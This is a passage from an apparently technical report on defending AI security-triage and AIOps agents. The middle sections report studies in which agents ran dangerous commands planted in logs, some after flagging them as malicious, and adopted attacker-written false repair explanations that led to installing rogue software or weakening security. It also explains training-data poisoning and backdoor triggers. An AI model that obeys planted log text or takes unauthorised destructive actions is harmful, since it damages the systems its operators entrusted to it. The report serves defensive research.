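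In early versions of the experiment, blocking a machine cut it off from the rest of the network, including the part that collected alerts, so the agent could no longer see activity on that machine. This would matter on a real network, where an agent that treats missing records as a sign of safety, as several triage designs did in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, might conclude that the block had worked. Nyberg and colleagues changed the block so that alerts could still get through.

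They also dropped an action that removed user accounts, because the attacker mostly took over the root account, which has full control of a machine, and removing it broke the machine. Other commands never ran because a queue was full, yet the system assumed they had succeeded. An agent should therefore check the result of an action separately, by a route that the action can't cut off.

### Automatic and human containment

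Canale compared automatic containment with human review on 73 simulated attacks. In the automatic version, the triage model isolated an account or machine whenever its verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts it classified as benign and left the rest to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
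| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic version contained attacks about three times as fast but stopped only about half as many, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. The two median times also cover different sets of attacks, so some of the speed difference may come from which attacks the model recognised.

Two of the model's 16 daily actions were taken against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an emergency. That is an error rate of 12.5%, far above the 1–2% that Slankamenac thought a business might accept. Requiring a confidence of 0.95 reduced the errors only to 1.3 of 14 daily actions, or about 9%, as one would expect if the model's stated confidence is only weakly related to the real probability.

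By the rule above, a verdict that is right seven times out of eight easily justifies isolating a laptop, but not blocking a server that 30 machines depend on. The test used unpoisoned data. Engineers handling an emergency already behave a lot like intruders, so an attacker might need to forge only a little evidence to get them locked out during one.

### False explanations that lead to harmful repairs

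Companies also use language-model agents to diagnose and repair failed services, as part of AIOps ("AI for IT operations"). Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security, 2026) that an outsider could choose the repair.

The attacker sends faulty requests to a public website. The application logs each error with part of the request, including text the attacker wrote. The errors also raise an alert, which activates the agent; in these tests, more than 100 errors within a minute were enough. The agent searches the logs for a cause and finds the attacker's text, which contains a plausible but false explanation and a matching fix. The attacker needs no account and no knowledge of the agent.

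The researchers tested three applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controls, reverting to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 180 trials, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of them. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes.

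The attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. The agent design made almost no difference. The application mattered more, because each one logs different parts of a request. The success rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel booking system that logged only the web addresses of requests, because URL encoding garbled the attacker's text. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better.

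Pasquini and colleagues tested ten common prompt injections from public sources, and none worked. They tried each one three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack, with the model's external safeguards turned off. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of the trials and ignored it in most of the others. A false explanation, by contrast, fits the agent's existing task of looking for a cause and a fix, much as a cover story does in triage. Commercial prompt injection detectors also missed these false explanations.

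Human approval may not offer much protection here. The agents often added correct details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not provided. Someone who checked those details before approving the repair would find them correct.

### Removing user-written text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a sanitiser, AIOpsShield, which removes the attacker's text before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends the application many faulty requests that contain a unique marker. The sanitiser then searches all logs, metrics and traces for the marker to find where users' text can end up. For each kind of record that contains the marker, a language model or a simple program writes a template that separates the users' text from the rest. The three applications needed 12, 84 and 132 templates.

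When the agent later requests telemetry, the sanitiser replaces each piece of user-written text with a label, such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. People can still read the original logs.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with the sanitiser in place, none succeeded, and the agents' ability to repair faults didn't noticeably decline. The sanitiser could still fail if its setup missed a place where users' text is recorded, or if a record has no regular structure for a template to match. The defender has an advantage here because it can read the application's code, which an outsider usually can't. The sanitiser doesn't protect against attackers who corrupt the agent's other sources, such as its tools.

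Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against agents in security operations centres too, but their defence would be harder to use there. An agent repairing a website needs the number of failed requests and the component that produced the errors, but seldom the text that users typed. In attack triage, that text may be the only evidence. If the sanitiser replaced a database command hidden in a web request with "Request 16", it would remove the attack from the agent's input along with any text meant to mislead the agent.

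A security team could run its signatures on the original text and pass only the results to the model, for example that request 16 matched a rule for SQL injection. The model would then lose any evidence the existing rules miss, and one reason to use a language model is to find attacks that those rules don't catch. The approach fits repairs better, because one agent could read the full text to decide whether there was an attack, while another, which has permission to change systems, would see only the sanitised version. None of these studies tested that arrangement, and a false verdict from the first agent could still mislead the second.

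### Agents that run commands from logs

Models differ greatly in how readily they carry out a repair they find in a log. In LogJack, Shah tested eight models five times on each of 32 cloud records containing planted commands. The agents could read logs and run commands, and were instructed to investigate and fix problems. Shah intercepted the commands before they could do damage.

The table gives the share of trials in which an agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one, then the share with any dangerous command. The last column gives the exact-match share when the instructions also barred the agent from carrying out repairs.

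| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Planted command, repairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

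Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials. It ran none on ten harmless records that Shah included for comparison, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of trials on the harmless records, slightly more than on the planted ones, so much of its behaviour may have been unrelated to the attack. Llama ran such commands in 44% of trials on the harmless records. Some of these records described incidents that people had already resolved, and an agent that repeats an old repair can cause an outage without any attacker.

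Models sometimes acted on an attack even after detecting it. Opus flagged the planted text in 80% of trials but still ran a dangerous command in 15.6%. In one case, Gemini identified a suspicious web address in the planted command, removed it, and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a live system.

Microsoft's cloud filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Telling the agent not to make repairs worked much better for most models, but Llama's 30% shows why a team shouldn't depend on an instruction. An agent without permission to change anything can't run a harmful repair, whatever the log contains.

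### Accidents that reached whole fleets

Security software often has deep access to every machine in an organisation, and vendors update its data many times a day. Two well-known accidents, neither involving poisoning, show what can happen when that data is bad.

On 21 April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus on computers running one version of Windows XP. The software removed or quarantined the file, and the computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The error was an ordinary false positive, but the software acted on it automatically, and the same update went to customers worldwide.

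On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection data to its software on Windows machines. According to the company's analysis, a rule in the file checked a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20. The attempt to read the missing value crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair machines that had already crashed, and somebody had to delete the file by hand on many of them.

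In both cases, customers' machines accepted the data because it came from a trusted vendor, so an attacker who corrupted a vendor's data before release could reach just as many machines. Withdrawing the data quickly may not undo the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in a little over an hour, but some customers needed days to recover.

### Limits on enforcement

Limits on an agent's actions have to be enforced outside the model, like the policies on closing alerts, because false evidence that misleads the model about an incident will also mislead it about whether its response is justified. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing down, for each level of autonomy, which tools an agent may use, what evidence it needs, which independent checks it must pass, and how to undo its changes. The survey found fairly strong evidence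 for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or act in a continuous loop.

**Staged rollout** limits the damage from mistakes that are quickly noticeable. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for this kind of file. The method is weaker against the repairs in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, because a service that has been returned to a vulnerable version usually still works normally. A rollout therefore also needs fixed security checks, such as whether the software comes from an approved source and whether the version has known flaws. Waiting between stages also gives a fast-moving attack time to spread to machines that haven't yet received the protection.

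An agent should try **reversible actions** first when they would stop the attack, such as quarantining a file instead of deleting it or suspending an account instead of removing it. It should save the previous state before making a change, and someone should test the restoration procedure, because some actions that look reversible are not. For example, a machine that the agent has disconnected from the network may be unable to receive the command to reconnect.

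Blocks can be set to expire unless new evidence justifies renewing them, so that an unnoticed mistake doesn't last for months. But an attacker can keep supplying new evidence, and a real intruder can wait for the block to end. A person should review the case after one or two renewals.

**Protected assets** are systems that the agent may not block or change without approval. They might include name servers, login servers, update servers, important partners, emergency accounts and the channel that carries the agent's own alerts. A protected server is an attractive place for an intruder to hide, so a serious alert about one should reach a person immediately.

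The need for **human approval** should depend on how many systems an action affects, not on how confident the model is. The approver needs to see the original evidence and know who could have written it, because a fluent summary may repeat the attacker's explanation. Requests also have to be rare enough for people to read them properly. A person who receives 76 a day, the number of daily reviews in Canale's test, may start approving them out of habit.

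Limits on single actions can miss the total effect of many small ones. Isolating one laptop costs 50 in the earlier example, which seems minor. But in a company like Canale's, an attacker who forged evidence against every device could make the agent isolate all 343, at a cost of 17,150. A cap of 20 automatic isolations a day would limit the cost to 1,000 a day and would still have allowed the 16 daily actions in Canale's test.

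An attacker could use false evidence to make the agent reach the cap before starting the real attack. People should therefore handle any cases after the cap is reached, starting with the most serious. A sudden rise in isolations is also worth investigating, since either a large attack is under way or someone is feeding the agent false evidence.

A cautious policy might let the agent refuse the late-night request for access to the live servers and block the unfamiliar laptop for an hour. Suspending the employee's account would need approval, because the employee might be the engineer on call. If the laptop is a legitimate replacement, the company loses an hour of one person's work.

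## Data lineage for training data, models and live evidence

Data lineage is the record of where data came from, who labelled or changed it, and which models and decisions used it. A team needs this record to trace which data caused a wrong decision and what else that data affected. Limits on enforcement reduce the damage from such a decision, but they don't provide this information. Without lineage, a team that finds one poisoned example may have to distrust everything its agent has learned.

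### What a lineage record holds

The table shows the record for one training example, an old alert that an analyst closed, in an invented company.

| Field | Example | What it helps investigators find |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Access log of file server 12 | Other data from the same machine |
| Collector | Log forwarder, version 3.1 | Records that a compromised forwarder handled |
| Time | Event at 02:14, arrival at 02:15 | Late or backdated records |
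| Content hash | Fingerprint of the exact contents | Later changes |
| Transformations | Parsed, cut to 400 characters, merged into an alert | The step that lost or altered evidence |
| Label and labeller | "Benign", from analyst account 7 | Other labels from the same account |
| Models | Triage model 14 | Models to retrain |
| Decisions | Alerts that model 14 judged | Verdicts to review |

Nobody can fill in the last two rows when the example arrives. The training software has to record which examples each model learned from, and the triage software has to record the model version, evidence and stored notes behind each verdict. The record should also show when a model supplied the label, because a system that trains on its own closures can reinforce its mistakes.

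### Tracing a wrongly closed alert

Suppose the agent closes an alert about a backup account that copied thousands of files at night. Three weeks later, the company learns that an intruder was using the account. The record of the verdict lists triage model 14 and the 25 events it read, but no memory notes, so a false memory didn't cause the mistake.

Investigators run the same events through model 14 again and through the previous version, model 13. Model 13 escalates the alert, while model 14 closes it again. Ordinary retraining also changes some verdicts, so the difference doesn't prove poisoning, but it narrows the search to the 2,000 examples that only model 14 was trained on. Of these, 120 describe backup accounts copying files at night, all labeled "benign". All 120 labels came from one analyst's account, over two nights when the analyst was on holiday. The team retrains model 14 without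 those examples, and the new version escalates the alert, so the labels very likely caused model 14 to close it.

The team then traces the effects forward. Whoever stole the analyst's account could have assigned other false labels, so the suspect batch includes all 300 examples labelled from that account after the theft. Model 14, model 15 (which was fine-tuned from model 14) and the calibrator used to determine when to trust a verdict all learned from this batch. Over 30 days, the two models closed 1,800 alerts, or 60 a day. Some of those closures became training labels, and two led to exceptions.

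Rereading 1,800 alerts would take analysts a long time, but model 13 can reclassify them quickly. If its results differ from the originals for 5%, analysts have 90 alerts to read, starting with those about backup accounts. They should also read a random sample of the other 1,710, because model 13 makes mistakes too.

To roll back, the team restores model 13 and its calibrator and deletes the two exceptions. It then retrains without the suspect batch or any labels from models 14 and 15. Training should start from model 13, because training a backdoored model further on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place.

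Language-model agents can make rollback harder because the server that runs the model may keep its working state for text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the model's input. Rebuilding the state fixed every case.

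### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Investigators can rely on lineage only if an attacker can't quietly rewrite it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a good modern hash. A log can protect its history by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

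hash of entry *i* = H(contents of entry *i*, hash of entry *i* − 1)

If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, changing an old entry breaks every later link. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so the owner should sign the newest hash or keep a copy of it elsewhere.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. An attestation is a signed statement about how a file came to exist. in-toto is an open framework in which each step of a production process generates a signed record of its input and output files, and a separate policy states who may carry out each step. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the build process. Level 1 requires a build record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record, and Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one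 another and protect its signing keys from them. Developers created both frameworks for ordinary software, but they could also cover a training run, because it too turns inputs into a file.

A bill of materials is an inventory of components. For an AI system, it can list the base model, adapters, datasets and software. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
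|---|---|---|
| Hash | The data matches a recorded version | Whether that version was already poisoned |
| Signature on data | The key holder approved this version | Whether the holder was honest, or someone stole the key |
| Build attestation | Which inputs and process the build service recorded | Whether the inputs were clean |
| Model signature | Who signed the model, and that it hasn't changed | Whether it contains a backdoor |
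| Bill of materials | What the supplier declares | Whether the list is complete and correct |

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) describes a manifest that combines several of these checks to protect datasets, training software and finished models. The manifest can also cover the test data, which an attacker might poison separately to hide the damage.

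Hashes stop one cheap form of data poisoning. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, estimates that effective poisoning of this kind often costs about $1,000 and sometimes only $60. If the dataset includes a hash of each original item, anyone who downloads the content can discard items that don't match their hashes.

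Hashes can't detect poisoning that happened before the curator calculated them. For example, Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to correct the changes. Every copy of the poisoned snapshot would then match its hash. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

### Leaving out one source at a time

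Lineage can also help find poison before anyone notices a wrong verdict. Nelson and colleagues' spam filter defence, which trained with and without each new email, is known as reject on negative impact (RONI). It works poorly when a single sample has too little effect to measure. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, tested whole groups instead. Their filter sorts samples by a feature that the attacker can't fake, such as the device that sent them, and removes a group G from the untrusted data U if

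accuracy of a model trained on U without G > accuracy of a model trained on all of U

It measures both accuracies on a small set of trusted data.

In the experiments, each simulated device sent either only good data or only poison. The table gives accuracy on an artificial problem with two classes, where guessing would score about 50%. The RONI column is for an improved version of RONI, and the last column gives the accuracy if the poison were removed perfectly.

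| Samples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Source filter | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

The source filter did better than RONI in three of these four cases, but in the other it made the model worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that rejecting an honest device does more harm when the device supplies a lot of data. In a test with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the filter needed at least 120 trusted samples to improve on no defence, and about 280 to come close to perfect removal.

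If no trusted data exists, the filter can set aside half of each group for testing. It must then exclude the suspect group from both the training and test data, or the attacker's wrong answers will count as correct. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poison only from the training data seemed to reduce accuracy from 82% to 78%. When they removed it from the test data too, accuracy rose to 93%.

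Testing groups of samples is much faster than testing each sample. OpenSOC-AI, the small triage model from an earlier section, took just under five minutes to train on 450 log entries. Testing each entry separately would take up to 37.5 hours, while testing ten sources would take about 50 minutes. For a large model, even ten extra training runs may cost too much.

The bigger problem for security agents is that a small backdoor can pass this test, because the trusted data may not contain the trigger. Even if one of 2,000 trusted samples did, accuracy would change by only 0.05 percentage points, which could easily be random variation between training runs. Clean-label poison is even harder to catch, because the attacker's files are real harmless programs and removing them might reduce accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues designed the filter for attackers who want to make a model generally inaccurate,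 and Baracaldo describes a separate method for backdoors, based on the model's internal activity.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another defence limits the effect of each poisoned sample without trying to find it. Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A sample's own contents determine which part it joins, so adding poison doesn't move the other samples. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists their work among robust training methods.

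Each added sample reaches one model and can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winning verdict to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. So *r* poisoned samples can't change the result if

2*r* < votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up

For example, suppose 80 of 101 models call a file malicious and 21 call it benign. The gap is 59, so up to 29 poisoned samples could not have changed the verdict. If the vote were 56 to 45, the limit would be 5. This guarantee, called a certificate, applies to each file separately and covers backdoors as well as other poisoning. It guarantees only that the verdict would have been the same without the poison, not that the verdict is correct.

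This defence has to run 101 models for every verdict, and each model is trained on about 1% of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. The certificate can cover at most half as many poisoned samples as there are models, which is 50 here. The clean-label backdoor in the earlier worked example used 200 files, so it exceeds that limit. A similar defence did little to stop the flipped-label attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues.

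Lineage might make the certificate more useful by allowing all the data from one source to be sent to the same model. The formula would then count poisoned sources instead of poisoned samples, so an attacker who submitted 200 files from one account could change only one vote. The defense would still fail against an attacker with enough accounts, and a model trained on only a few sources might do badly on data from others. Neither paper tests this variation.

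### Marking what outsiders wrote

A running agent also needs lineage for live evidence. A good starting point is Manivannan and Alharthi's distinction between fields that a cloud provider fills in and fields that its clients fill in. The collection system can identify which software wrote each field, so it can label the field before any language model reads the text.

The label then has to survive every later step. Otherwise, when one agent summarises a command line for another, an intruder's claim can arrive as a colleague's finding, much as the false laptop approval did through memory. A simple rule prevents this:

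trust in a summary = lowest trust of anything it was based on

Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark that tested for a similar failure when agents merged old memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged memory kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions this loss caused.

The lowest-trust rule can mark too much material as untrusted. One command line written by an outsider would make a summary of 25 events untrusted, even if the other 24 came from reliable systems. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording the source of each claim.

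The attacker must also be unable to influence the labels. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line of text defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool's output to the request that produced it fixed this, because the software no longer relied on text inside the output. Zhang and colleagues add a check on the output's format. For example, a sentence in a field that should contain only "true" or "false" is a warning sign.

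Shah and Kathrotia built a system that records eight kinds of transfer, including reading a tool's output, shortening a conversation, writing to memory and giving a task to another agent. Each record contains hashes and labels for the inputs and outputs, along with any approvals, and a hash chain links the records. They tested it on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults such as a forged source, a lost label or the reuse of an old approval.

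| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the fields that link outputs to inputs, the share of faulty steps that the system identified dropped to 48.3%. These results are probably close to a best case, because the planted faults were of types the records were meant to catch. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the system needs broader testing on live agents. An attacker might also flood it with events or act through a channel it doesn't record.

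Recording each transfer takes little time or storage. Fixed checks took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per transfer, and the average record took up 524 bytes. In Canale's simulated company, triage receives at most 25 events for each of 85 daily alerts, so recording the transfer of all 2,125 events would take about one megabyte a day. Checks that call a language model are slower, and an attacker could try to mislead that model too.

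With labels in place, the policy can enforce the citation rule suggested earlier, which rejects benign verdicts that rest only on an outsider's text. However, a misled model's verdict might still pass if it also cites something trustworthy but irrelevant, such as the time of the event. A stricter policy would run the model again with the outsider's text hidden, and close the alert only if both verdicts were benign. That would add at most 85 model calls a day in Canale's company. The second run should still include any signature matches, in case the hidden text contains the attack itself. The studies above did not test these rules.

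### A true record of a lie

Lineage shows where data came from and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether it is true. In the earlier example of the loaned laptop, the intruder used an employee's account to tell the agent that the IT department had approved the device. A signed record of that message would pass every check because its account, time and hash would all be correct. The false labels from the stolen analyst account could also have valid signatures.

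Content credentials are signed details about a file's origin and edits. According to the NSA guidance, they help people judge whether content is authentic, but they can't establish that it is true.

Lineage can still keep such a claim marked unconfirmed until the agent finds a matching entry in the device inventory. It also shows whether that confirmation is independent. An entry that the same employee's account created an hour earlier adds very little support.

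### What official guidance and EU law require

The NSA guidance recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop and audit the whole database. Buyers should consider asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, although that wouldn't cover a backdoor the supplier hasn't found.

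Two other recommendations fit poorly with the research on poisoning. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, but later results from Souly and colleagues suggest this would do little. It also treats gradual changes as more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be attacks. That may be true on average, but the attackers in the baseline experiments deliberately made gradual changes.

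The US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers poisoning in the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2. It is a voluntary reference that classifies attacks on machine learning and describes defences and their limits, so an organisation can't comply with it as it would with a law.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures against data poisoning and model poisoning, where appropriate, but only for high-risk AI systems. Developers of such systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

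These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that both dates are fixed, so a delay in technical standards won't move them. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

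Most AI security agents will probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act's critical infrastructure category, which covers "safety components". The act explains that components used solely for cybersecurity should not qualify (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The Commission's draft guidelines, issued in May 2026, make the same distinction, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding.

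In an example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that watches an electricity grid's communication networks for attacks isn't high-risk, because it only alerts security staff and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. A system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support shutdown decisions is high-risk.

An agent that could disconnect a grid controller by itself would be a harder case. Its only purpose might be cybersecurity, but the 2026 regulation's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A security agent that assesses employees' behaviour might also be high-risk, because Annex III covers workforce management.

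The 2026 regulation also lets some high-risk systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements. That law covers much commercial security software, including products the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk.

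## Adversarial testing of security agents

Adversarial testing lets a team look for bad decisions in advance, whereas lineage helps trace them after somebody has noticed them. The team corrupts a copy of its own agent's data and measures what goes wrong.

### Why accuracy tests miss poisoning

An accuracy test can miss a backdoor because none of its examples contains the trigger, or because the hidden attacks are too few to affect overall accuracy. Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned models scored 82.7% on validation alerts while dismissing all of one user's attacks.

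The test may even favour the poisoned model, because teams often set aside a random part of their data for testing, and any false labels end up there too. The poisoned dataset in that experiment had 1,100 alerts, of which 100 were attacks by "Alice" labelled benign. A random tenth of it would include about ten of these. The test would count dismissing them as correct, so a sound model that caught them would lose about nine percentage points. The reported 82.7% matches 91 correct answers out of 110 and can't come from a set of 100, so the test set may have included some of Alice's mislabelled alerts.

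### One test for each kind of corruption

Each test below compares two runs, one on clean data and one on the same data after corruption. An attack counts as lost if it raises an alert in the clean run but not in the corrupted run. Added false alarms are the extra false positives per day in the corrupted run. Harmful actions are enforcement actions that are taken against harmless systems or make a system less secure. The team also records how long people take to notice the corruption and to undo its effects.

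| Corruption | Test | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Plant known poison in a copy of the training pipeline | Attacks lost, added false alarms, share of poison found |
| Hidden exemption | Swap users, machines and other identities in attack alerts | Attacks lost for each identity |
| Shifted baseline | Replay slow drift | Days until the detector misses the attack, added false alarms |
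| Misleading evidence or memory | Run one investigation clean and contaminated | Attacks lost, extra time and effort |
| False grounds for an automatic action | Rehearse enforcement on a replica | Harmful actions, time to detect and undo |

### Planting known poison

The team picks a trigger, adds poisoned samples to copies of the pipeline, trains a model with each copy and checks whether the team's usual controls find the poison. Some triggers should have common values, because the filter that Utomo and colleagues tested found all the poison with the rarest values but little of the rest. Some of the poison should be designed to cause false alarms. The people looking for the poison shouldn't know which copies contain it, and a few copies should contain none.

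Those clean copies are needed to interpret the result, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows. Let q₁ be the share of poisoned models that the search flags and q₀ the share of clean models that it flags. When the search finds nothing, the odds that a model is poisoned change by a factor of

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If a team thinks a downloaded model has a 10% chance of being poisoned, the odds are 1 to 9. If its search flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones, finding nothing multiplies those odds by 1/9 and lowers the chance to 1.2%. If the search still flags 90% of poisoned models but flags 85% of clean ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 2/3 and lowers the chance only to 6.9%. The 90% detection rate may also be too optimistic, since a real attacker could be better at hiding poison than the team's own testers.

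This test requires retraining the model. A customer who can't retrain a vendor's model can still run the other four tests, which only require control over what the agent reads and which systems it can change.

### Swapping identities

Testers often don't know the correct verdict for every alert. Metamorphic testing doesn't require them to, because it checks whether related inputs produce consistent outputs. *MT4DP* (2025) uses it to look for poisoning in code-search models by comparing the results of two queries with the same meaning. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) applies it to a security analyser. If a programmer rewrites code without removing its flaw, the analyser should still report the flaw.

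To test a triage agent, the tester takes an attack alert and replaces the user's name with each of the other names in the company. The agent's verdict should stay the same. Some differences between people can justify a different verdict, such as whether they are on call, so the test copy should give everyone the same role and history.

Testers need to compare the result with that of a model trained without poison. Even without poison, the Qwen model that Karlsen and Eilertsen trained dismissed 71% of Alice's attacks. Suppose a model has a 71% chance of dismissing each attack alert, independently of the others and regardless of whom it concerns. If the tester tries ten attack alerts per person, the model has a 0.71¹⁰, or 3.3%, chance of dismissing all ten for a given person. In a company of 200 people, six or seven would seem to have a hidden exemption purely by chance. With 30 alerts per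 person, the expected number of such people falls to 0.007.

That larger test takes 6,000 model calls, which would cost about $54 at the $0.009 per call that Canale paid for Gemini 4. Testing every pair of 200 people and 343 devices would take about two million calls and cost about $18,500. Identity swaps are a cheap way to find an exemption for one user or machine, but soon become impractical if the trigger combines several fields.

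### Replaying slow drift

To test a baseline, the team replays a month of recorded activity into a copy of the detector, adding small daily steps towards a planned attack. After each simulated day, it tries the attack on a frozen copy. It records the first day on which the attack gets through and whether any safeguard reacted earlier. The team should try several speeds, because filters that reject sudden changes may accept slow ones.

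The replay should also include legitimate changes. In Canale's simulation, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised one pipeline's false positives from 30 to 35 a day. A safeguard that froze the baseline after an increase of that size would also stop the detector from learning about ordinary changes, and might cause more false alarms than it prevented.

### The same investigation with and without traps

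*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and contaminated versions of the same task. The agents solved web hacking challenges, each of which hides a "flag", a secret string that the agent can get only by exploiting a flaw in the site. The contaminated version keeps the same flaw and solution but adds a trap, such as a pointer to a fake administration page or a false sign that the agent has succeeded.

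Six models tried 11 clean challenges five times each and captured the flag in 136 of 330 attempts, or 41%. A trap can't reduce success on a challenge that no model solves, so the main comparison uses the five challenges solved most often. The researchers tested three models on all 14 traps but, to save money, tested GPT-5 only on the five that had hurt those models' performance most.

The traps' effect on success varied widely between models. Traps that sent the agent elsewhere reduced GPT-OSS 120B's captures by about half to two thirds, while Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. The traps increased effort more consistently. Agents that still captured the flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. A clean success usually took 10 to 30 turns, so a team that measured only success would miss a large delay.

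Hidden markers in the traps recorded whether an agent followed them:

| Model | Runs that followed a trap | Success after following it | Success otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek followed traps most often but recovered. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on them, compared with about 4 for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that leaving a trap matters more than avoiding it. That is plausible, but an agent that is already performing poorly may explore more and find more traps, which would exaggerate the difference between the last two columns.

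The traps were fixed in advance, each combination had only five trials, and there was no control with harmless text of the same length. The percentages don't carry over to triage because the tasks were attacks on websites. A SOC could still use the method by running the same alert with and without a forged record that the incident was already resolved, or with and without a false note in the agent's memory.

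### How agents fail on clean evidence

A test with poisoned data is hard to interpret if the agent investigates badly even without poisoning. ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built in October 2026, tests how well agents investigate without poisoning. It replays recorded logs through a live SIEM, a system that collects and searches security records. The agent receives one of 1,247 alerts and has to find the other evidence itself.

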